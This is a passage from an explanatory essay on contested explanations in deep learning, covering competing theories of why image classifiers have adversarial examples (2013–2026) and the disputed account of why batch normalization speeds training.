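"Never" is still too strong. The bound is decades old, but the earliest useful values for neural networks that Wilson cites date from 2017, a year after Zhang's experiment. Meanwhile, textbooks had taught the opposite. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook showed a Bayesian criterion selecting a polynomial of intermediate size. Wilson attributes this to Bishop's prior, which treated high and low powers alike, and says that another prior could have favoured a polynomial of any size.

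Practitioners had been told that a model with more parameters than examples, trained to zero training error, would do badly on new data. That belief was overturned, but the bias–variance theory was only refined, since it still holds with a better measure of complexity than the number of parameters. The older theory also does not explain why training finds compressible networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes working out which solutions training tends to reach as "a challenging puzzle", and Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased toward simple solutions than small ones are.

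## Competing explanations of adversarial examples, 2013–2026

Adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice, could fool even the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They were easy to produce, but researchers still disagree about why they exist.

### Rare pockets in the space of images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied. For a version of AlexNet (2012), a typical change per pixel of about 0.65% of the range from black to white was enough to make the network label a whole set of photographs as ostriches.

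Random changes to an image do much less harm than adversarial ones. On the MNIST digits, adversarial changes of typically 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks, including networks trained on different sets of digit images. Images designed to fool a network with two layers of 200 units fooled one with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never did.

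Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of the space of possible images, so rare that an ordinary test image almost never falls into one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrated the analogy with a rule that labels numbers as positive or negative and is right for every irrational number but wrong for every rational one. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so the rule does perfectly on a random test, but every number has rational numbers, which the rule mislabels, arbitrarily close to it.

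The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that it could because deep networks are highly non-linear, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. A linear classifier, which only multiplies pixels by weights and adds up the results, was about as easy to fool as two networks with two hidden layers each. Fooling it took a typical change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks.

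### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the opposite claim, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument begins with a linear classifier. Its score for an image, called the activation, is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the pixels and the w's are the weights. This sum is written w·x for short. If η is a change to the image, the new activation is

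w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than ε. The most damaging change adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then raises the activation by ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

The change to each pixel is never more than ε, however large the image, but the shift in the activation grows with the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the activation shifts by 3.9. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14. The argument also explains why random noise does so little harm.

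Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers keep deep networks close to linear, for instance by using rectified linear units, because this makes them easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel can replace that pixel's weight. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass. The attack, which they named the fast gradient sign method, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

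With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The earlier search had needed a slow optimisation for every image, but this attack was fast enough to use during training. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, a method called adversarial training, and the network's error on such examples fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Adversarial training became a standard defence.

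The linear explanation also accounted for facts that the pocket explanation did not. It explained why linear classifiers were vulnerable. It predicted that wrong labels would persist over a wide range of ε along the attack direction, and they did. It also explained why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task should learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one network's weights will also line up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by showing a linear classifier images designed to fool a deep network. When both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A much less linear kind of network agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time.

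Goodfellow and colleagues also counted the success of their attack as evidence for the linearity explanation, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. A small step in the direction that raises the loss will raise it for any smooth function, linear or not, so this doesn't show that linearity is why such a small step is enough to change the model's prediction. The explanation was untested, and few people had reason to check it, since the attack worked for anyone who only wanted a supply of adversarial examples.

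### Tanay and Griffin's objections

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted" and set out to refute it. Their first objection was that it considers how the shift in activation, εmn, grows with n, but ignores the original activation, w·x, which is also a sum over n pixels. If the image gets larger while the pixels and weights keep the same typical values, the shift and the original activation both grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays the same. A larger image therefore lets the attacker shift the activation more, but changing the label also requires a larger shift.

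They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total) and then on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 (40,000 in total). Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% on unaltered digits. Getting them to misclassify 99% of the digits required a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones. The altered digits looked much the same at both sizes, so having about fifty times as many dimensions had not made the classifier more vulnerable.

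Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, so the experiment does not show whether more detailed images are easier to attack. But the linear explanation depended on the number of dimensions, not the amount of detail, so the result is clear evidence against it.

The second objection was that some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin made 100-by-100-pixel images in which the left half was random noise and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class labelled new ones perfectly. It ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight.

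Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes images with a black right half from images with a white one by giving each of the 5,000 pixels in that half a weight of 1. A black half scores 0, a white half scores 5,000, and the boundary is at 2,500. Changing each of those pixels by ε shifts the score by 5,000ε, so ε has to reach 0.5 before the label changes. By then the right half is mid-grey, and a person would hesitate too. ε has to reach 0.5 however many pixels there are, so linearity in many dimensions is not sufficient to cause adversarial examples.

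Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether linear classifiers and deep networks suffer from the same problem. The changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep network on photographs are invisible and look like noise when magnified. An explanation of the errors on digits might therefore have little to do with the errors on photographs.

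### Boundary tilting

One explanation of adversarial examples starts from the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and hardly vary at all in some directions. A classifier can give a large weight to one of those directions without making mistakes on real images, but its boundary then passes so close to them that a small change can push an image across it.

A toy example with two numbers per image shows how a classifier can be accurate but easy to fool. Suppose the first number, x₁, is −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the second, x₂, is always 0. One classifier uses the sign of x₁, and another uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. Both classify every image correctly because x₂ is 0. An attacker has to change x₁ by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by changing x₂ by slightly more than 0.01. The second classifier's boundary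 is almost at right angles to the first's, which Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting.

"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" (2016) measured the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by the angle between its boundary and the one halfway between the average images of the two classes. The paper showed that this angle can be extreme even when images vary a little in the direction that allows the tilt. If images vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees can change the labels the classifier gives to just 0.2% of them.

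Overfitting might tilt a boundary this way, since a large weight on a direction in which the data vary little can help the classifier fit a few awkward training examples. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt. Szegedy and colleagues had reported a consistent result in 2013. When they raised the penalty on a linear classifier, the change needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, although its error on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%. The mathematics behind this explanation covers only linear classifiers, so it applies to deep networks only by analogy.

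The linear explanation persisted after the refutation. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) still described the fast attack as exploiting the linearity of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) called the linear explanation one of the most widely held theories and attributed its popularity to the attack's effectiveness.

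The 2019 paper also tested the linear explanation's basic assumption, that deep networks are locally linear. A network of rectified linear units is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so its output along any straight line through the space of images is made up of linear pieces. If the network were linear around an image, the line from that image to its adversarial version would stay within one piece. The line crossed many pieces, and lines in the direction of the fast attack tended to cross more than lines in random directions. The network is therefore not exactly linear around an image, but the number of pieces doesn't show how far from linear it is, because neighbouring pieces can have nearly the same slope.

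### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the invisible changes alter patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

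average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose x₂ in the toy case is 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, instead of always 0. The scaled feature 100x₂ then equals the label, and its average agreement is 1. If an attacker can change x₂ by 0.03, the scaled feature moves by 3 and its worst-case agreement is −2, so it is useful but not robust. The feature x₁ also has an agreement of 1, but the same change only lowers it to 0.97, so x₁ is robust. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because both lower the loss on unaltered images.

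To test the idea on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues first built a "robustified" version of the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they recorded the activity of the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activity, and gave the result the label of the training image. In principle, only the features that the robust network used still matched the labels. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network.

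They then trained new networks on both sets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original test images. The attack sizes below are the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. At a size of 0.5, the typical pixel changes by less than 1% of the brightness range.

| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
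| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified images, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control images, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data had made ordinary training produce a partly robust network. The vulnerability could not come from the training method alone.

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to the next class on the list, then labeled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new set was wrong. A picture of a cat, for example, still looked like a cat but was labeled "deer". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

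The new network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing among ten classes. It gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, only 16.2% of the time. If it had learned from what people can see in the images, it would have given the shifted label and scored close to zero. If the slight changes were only quirks of the first network, it would have learned nothing about real deer from them. The changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones.

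On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the network trained on shifted labels scored 64.4%. Choosing the wrong labels at random gave higher scores, 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on ImageNet, but these are harder to interpret. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Discussion and Author Responses*, using the example of a visible feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label is 0. If the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the assigned label, the agreement becomes 0.1, and a network can learn something true from a visible feature. If every label is swapped, the agreement starts at −1 and the same change only raises it to −0.9, so a network that learns from the visible feature still learns the wrong answer. The shifted-label score of 43.7% is therefore the better evidence.

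Invisible features also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs will pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from these labels.

These results counted against several rival explanations. Adversarial training produces fairly robust networks, which contradicts some theorists' argument that in high dimensions any boundary must pass close to most images. Ilyas and colleagues also rejected overfitting as the explanation, because overfitted quirks would not help a network label new photographs. This is a good objection to boundary tilting as Tanay and Griffin mainly presented it. But their mathematics also allowed for tilts that improve accuracy, as happens in the toy case once x₂ differs between the classes,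 so the two accounts are closer than the disagreement between them suggests.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that features invisible to humans could not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran searched for image changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, still gave the right label. The resulting images fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but made a newly trained network give the same wrong label only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for images made by the standard method.

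Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new images gave the correct label for 2.8% of ordinary photographs and the shifted label for 70.8%. The changes to the images contained almost nothing that helped to classify real photographs. Nakkiran calls such changes bugs, meaning peculiarities of a single network.

The repeat experiment also showed that the original result depends on the kind of attack. When Nakkiran used the standard method with a limit on the change to each pixel, the new network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct label 23.7% of the time. Since 23.7% is still well above chance, the invisible patterns were present, but in this case the network relied more on what people can see.

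Nakkiran's other example has no invisible features to exploit. Each image is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear rule can withstand a change of 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a large network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, which is broadly consistent with Tanay and Griffin's account.

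Engstrom and colleagues, who had run the original experiments, replied that they had meant to claim only that useful features cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs would not be enough to remove it. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's changes did not transfer to other models and that models trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports the link between transfer and useful features. The reply describes the experiments accurately, but it defends a narrower claim than the title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" had suggested.

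Many readers took up the broader version. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, wrote that it had been "widely accepted ever since". They tested whether non-robust features would also help networks trained without labels. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from images alone: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. They used each method to train networks on robustified images and on the control images, which contain mostly non-robust features, then fitted a simple linear classifier to what the networks had learned.

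Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by what the same method achieved with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the robustified images kept at least 79.1% of the usual accuracy under all four methods. The non-robust images worked well in training with labels but kept only 30.7% under the worst of the other methods. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

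Whether these features count as real depends on the definition. Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every training method. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that the features help to predict labels, and the results from training with labels still support that claim. But the new experiments undermine the idea that these features are simply present in the data for any network to find.

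Li and colleagues also doubted the robustified images, and their tests showed that the robustness Ilyas and colleagues had obtained from data alone was real but limited. Under a stronger attack of size 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, not far below the original 21.85%. But when the attack could change any pixel by up to 4/255, the best accuracy they report for a network trained with labels was about 12%, and the worst of the four methods gave 0.23%.

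### Superposition

These accounts all describe images, boundaries or training data. A more recent explanation, based on superposition, instead describes how a network stores its features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature, in this account, corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store five features if their directions are spread evenly, 72 degrees apart.

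Features stored this way interfere with each other. When one feature is fully active, each neighbour appears to be active at cos 72°, or 0.31. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and treating negative results as zero. But if both neighbours of a feature are active together, their interference adds up to 0.62, and a false reading of 0.31 remains after the subtraction. Such combinations are rare in training if most features are absent from most images, so they do little harm there, but an attacker can create them on purpose.

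In a larger layer, the effect adds up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target itself were fully active. This is the same arithmetic as Goodfellow and colleagues' εmn, with overlaps in place of weights and the number of interfering features in place of the number of pixels. The total therefore depends on how the network has packed its features, not on the size of the image.

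In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between adversarial examples and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has hidden units. Gorton and Lewis tested this further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using Elhage's toy network, which compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the network represents. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, with each feature present 10% to 100% of the time. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack.

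In one exception, vulnerability dropped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, where a feature does no harm because it pushes its partner's reading below zero. The arrangement of features evidently matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition in the toy networks. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their level of superposition, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

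Tests on real networks were much more limited. Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure its superposition directly. They also had no way to raise or lower it, so they could not test whether superposition causes vulnerability outside the toy networks. They could only compare versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, with different amounts of adversarial training.

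For this they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to split a model's internal activity into separate features. These reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but the activity of robust networks might also vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct however much the features overlapped. Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, and nobody has an independent way to check it here.

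They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the theory well. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, which fits less well, although that method is a weaker attack.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. To test this, Elimadi trained the same kind of toy network on artificial data with 30 strong features, meant to be robust, and 70 faint ones, meant to be non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped all 70 faint features and kept all 30 strong ones at each of the four levels of feature rarity tested. At the two levels where features were rarest, ordinary training dropped none.

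The match is perfect, but the set-up made it likely. The strong features were up to thirty times as strong as the faint ones. When about three strong features are active, which is typical at the rarest level, the attack can change the input by roughly 1, while a faint feature is never stronger than 0.2. An attack can therefore overwhelm any faint feature, and the network loses very little by dropping it. The data also has no labels, so "non-robust" only means faint, whereas non-robust features mattered in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues because they helped to predict the label.

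### Whether the question was settled

Researchers still have not settled why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025 that no explanation was widely accepted, and Elimadi called it an open problem in 2026.

The linear explanation in its original form was overturned, since neither linearity nor a large number of dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin had shown this by 2016, but their refutation seems to have had less effect than a more attractive theory, which Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. The linear explanation was still prominent then, but by 2023 Li and colleagues were treating the newer theory as the common belief. Critics soon had to narrow the newer theory as well.

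The 43.7% score was still progress, because any later theory has to explain it and the idea of meaningless pockets can't. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacks combine useful features that interfere with one another, so a network trained on the altered images learns something true. That is possible, but they did not test it.

Adversarial examples may be hard to explain partly because researchers expect a single cause. Nakkiran's example with black and white squares shows that overfitting can produce them without any invisible features, and the experiment with shifted labels shows that useful features can produce them too. Superposition could contribute in both cases or in neither. The most direct test would be to reduce superposition in a full-sized network without changing its training data or accuracy, and see whether the network becomes harder to fool.

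## The untested explanation of batch normalization, 2015–2018

Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a neural network while it trains. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and proposed an explanation for why it speeds up training. Within three years, most deep networks used the method and most researchers accepted the explanation, although hardly anyone had tested it.

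### Normalizing a batch

For each unit, batch normalization takes the values x that the unit produces across a batch of training examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies by γ and adds β, two parameters that training adjusts:

output = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Suppose a unit produces 3, 9, 11 and 17 for a batch of four images. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the unit outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. Training can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss, since γ = 5 and β = 10 would restore the original values. After training, the network may have to label a single image, so it uses averages of the mean and standard deviation collected during training.

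If the unit's weights double, its values become 6, 18, 22 and 34. The mean and standard deviation double too, so the normalized values stay the same.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a version of Inception trained on ImageNet. The original network took 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy, and adding normalization cut that to 13.3 million. With five times the learning rate and several smaller changes, the normalized network needed only 2.1 million. At that higher learning rate, the original network's parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

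### The moving target

In statistics, covariate shift means that a model's inputs in use follow a different distribution from its training inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that every layer of a network has this problem during training, because its inputs come from earlier layers whose weights keep changing. They defined internal covariate shift as the change in the distribution of a network's activations (the values its units produce) due to changes in its parameters during training. On their account, each layer has to keep readjusting to new inputs, and normalization lets it learn faster by holding the mean and variance of those inputs steady.

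Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence was a plot of one typical unit in a small network trained on the MNIST digits. The unit's inputs drifted a lot in the ordinary network and much less in the normalized one. But the method is designed to steady the inputs' mean and variance, so the plot could not show that steadier inputs made training faster. They also listed other benefits, including tolerance of higher learning rates, and left the precise effect on gradients for later work.

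Other researchers adopted the explanation along with the method. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem" and proposed a new technique for removing the shift. By 2018 Ioffe and Szegedy's paper had more than 6,000 citations. That year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues wrote in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that the shift was the most widely accepted explanation for the method's success, but they found little concrete evidence for it.

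There was already some evidence against the explanation. In November 2015, Dmytro Mishkin and Jiri Matas proposed choosing the starting weights so that every layer's outputs were normalized when training began. Nothing kept the outputs normalized afterwards, so the shift could return, yet the networks did only slightly worse than with batch normalization. In *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018), Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues cited this as a good reason to doubt the explanation. They also complained that the shift was defined too vaguely for the explanation to be easily refuted.

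### The alchemy speech

Ali Rahimi of Google raised the problem in public in December 2017, in a speech accepting an award with Benjamin Recht at the NIPS conference. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, and used batch normalization as an example. Researchers said it worked by reducing internal covariate shift, but Rahimi asked where they had shown this, or even defined the term. That was slightly unfair, since the 2015 paper had a one-sentence definition and the MNIST plot. The audience applauded for 40 seconds, according to Hutson (2018), in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*

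Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also warned that an attitude like Rahimi's had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees.

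Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that Rahimi replied within hours, asking for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun answered that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said they mainly wanted controlled experiments, not more theory. They added that Rahimi had accidentally left out a sentence saying how well batch normalization worked. They also withdrew part of another example because the instability they had blamed on gradient descent came from a software bug.

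LeCun was right that nobody should give up a useful method because it lacks a theory. But researchers were already repeating a theory of batch normalization, and testing it took only ordinary networks and a small benchmark.

### Putting the shift back

Santurkar and colleagues ran that test by training three versions of VGG, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10: one without normalization, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than one, and its distribution changed at every step, so the layers' inputs kept shifting.

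The noisy network trained almost as fast as the normalized one and much faster than the ordinary one, even though its activations were less stable than the ordinary network's. If steady inputs were the reason for fast training, the noise should have removed the advantage over the ordinary network.

The same noise was strong enough to stop the ordinary network from training at all. In the normalized network, the next normalization removes any shift shared by the whole batch, so the disturbance can't build up from layer to layer. The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility that normalization protects a network from disturbances, even though the network's layers don't need steady inputs to learn quickly.

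A defender of the original explanation could still say that the mean and variance were the wrong things to measure. A more relevant test is whether a layer's weight update is still right after the earlier layers have changed. Santurkar and colleagues measured this by computing a layer's gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to its weights, before and after updating all the earlier layers.

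For example, suppose a network has two layers with one weight each and predicts w₁w₂. The right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the slope of the loss with respect to w₂ is 1, and the training step uses this slope to update w₂. At a learning rate of 0.1, the same step moves w₁ to 0.8, where the slope with respect to w₂ is 0.48 with w₂ still at 2. The new measure of the shift is the difference between the two slopes, 0.52.

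By this measure, VGG had about as much shift with batch normalization as without it, or more. The contrast was greater in a network of 25 linear layers, which had almost no shift without normalization. With normalization, its gradients before and after the update were nearly uncorrelated, yet it trained much better.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried other ways of rescaling activations, which made the distributions shift more than in an ordinary network but improved training about as much as batch normalization did. Their experiments overturned the belief that batch normalization works by steadying the distribution of each layer's inputs.

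### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization instead makes the loss surface smoother, so that the loss and its slope change less over a given step. The two flats from the first section show why this would help. The curvature of the loss for these flats, the rate at which its slope changes, is 5² + 8² = 89 everywhere. Gradient descent on such a curve diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so lower curvature allows larger steps. Here the limit is about 0.022, which is why 0.01 worked and 0.03 did not.

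They measured smoothness by moving along the gradient at each point in training and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less in the normalized VGG than in the ordinary one.

They also proved a bound for a single normalized layer. Adding a constant to all of a unit's values in a batch makes no difference after normalization, and neither does stretching them away from their mean. The loss therefore can't slope in either of those directions. For slopes with respect to the unit's values, the bound is

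(slope with normalization)² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [(slope without)² − (part due to a common shift)² − (part due to stretching)²]

The two subtractions can only reduce the slope. The factor in front reduces it only if σ is larger than γ, and they reported that σ tends to be large in practice.

Bjorck and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion the same year by comparing learning rates. They trained a 110-layer residual network, which has skip connections that add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. With batch normalization, the network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. Without batch normalization, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and ended with lower accuracy.

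They then trained the normalized network at a learning rate of 0.0001 too, and it did no better than the unnormalized one. Most of the benefit evidently came from the higher learning rate that normalization allowed. There was an earlier sign of this in Ioffe and Szegedy's results, where normalization alone had cut the number of steps by only slightly more than half.

Bjorck and colleagues also found that large steps failed without normalization because activations then grew from layer to layer until the output exploded. Batch normalization prevented this by resetting the activations' scale at every layer. A single normalization at the end of the network allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave about two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy.

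### How the replacement fared

The smoothness explanation had better evidence from the start, and some later theory supported it. In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) calculated that normalization flattens the loss surface. They used this result to predict the largest workable learning rate, and their experiments supported the prediction.

But this explanation does not hold for every network. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) measured curvature directly and found that removing batch normalization from a 20-layer residual network made the loss surface flatter, while removing it from networks of 32 and 38 layers led to sharper minima, as the explanation predicts. They pointed out that the 2018 theory leaves out interactions between layers. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) showed that in very deep networks without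 skip connections, batch normalization makes gradients explode at the start of training.

A more general difficulty is that curvature depends on the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) examined training in which every step uses the whole training set. The largest curvature rose until it hovered just above 2 divided by the learning rate, with or without batch normalization. The experiments gave no evidence that normalization made the surface smoother along the training path. These results do not carry over exactly to training in small batches, but they make it harder to treat smoothness as a fixed property that normalization gives a network.

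Santurkar and colleagues' 2018 proof that batch normalization puts the starting weights closer to a good solution was also wrong. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (Dannemann and Junike, 2025) gives a counterexample with one unit and three training examples. The starting weights were already the best ones for the unnormalized network but not for the normalized one, so normalization moved the solution further away. By then a textbook had repeated the false result. The counterexample shows only that normalization doesn't always improve the starting point, which is a weaker claim than the title suggests, and it doesn't affect the 2018 paper's main bound on slopes.

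Other researchers explained the benefit in terms of the weights. Doubling a normalized unit's weights leaves its output unchanged but halves the gradient, so the next step is half as long. Since the weights are also twice as large, that step changes their direction only about a quarter as much. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) argued that this effect automatically adjusts the effective learning rate. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributed part of the speed to separating the length of the weights from their direction.

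In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020), De and Smith proposed an explanation specific to residual networks. At the start of training, batch normalization shrinks what each group of layers adds to its input, so the group passes its input on almost unchanged. This makes very deep networks trainable. They then got the same effect by choosing suitable starting weights, and trained deep residual networks without normalization. They also found that higher learning rates helped little when batches were small, which limits Bjorck and colleagues' conclusion. These explanations are mostly compatible, and their relative importance seems to depend on the network and the batch size.

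### Networks without normalization

By 2021, image networks could match the best results without any normalization. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) used a method that limits each gradient relative to the size of the weights it changes. Its largest network reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record for training without extra data. A smaller one matched the accuracy of a leading normalized network and trained 8.7 times faster.

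Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which takes the mean and variance across the units for one example instead of across a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that plotting layer normalization's outputs against its inputs often gives an S-shaped curve like the function tanh. They replaced layer normalization with tanh(αx), where α is a learned parameter. With α = 1, an input of 0.2 hardly changes, while an input of 10 comes out just below 1. The resulting transformers matched or outperformed normalized ones on images, language and other data.

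The new function doesn't calculate a mean or a variance, so it cannot hold either fixed. *SCALAR* (2025) suggests that the benefit may come from squashing extreme values. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched for better functions and found a related S-shaped curve that outperformed both tanh and layer normalization on images, speech and DNA. These results overturn the belief that transformers need normalization layers, but they are only indirect evidence about why batch normalization helps convolutional networks.

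Researchers are still finding side effects of normalization. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that subtracting the mean also stops weights from drifting steadily negative, as they can with some common types of unit. Many recent networks use a version of normalization without the subtraction, so they lack this protection.

### What the error cost

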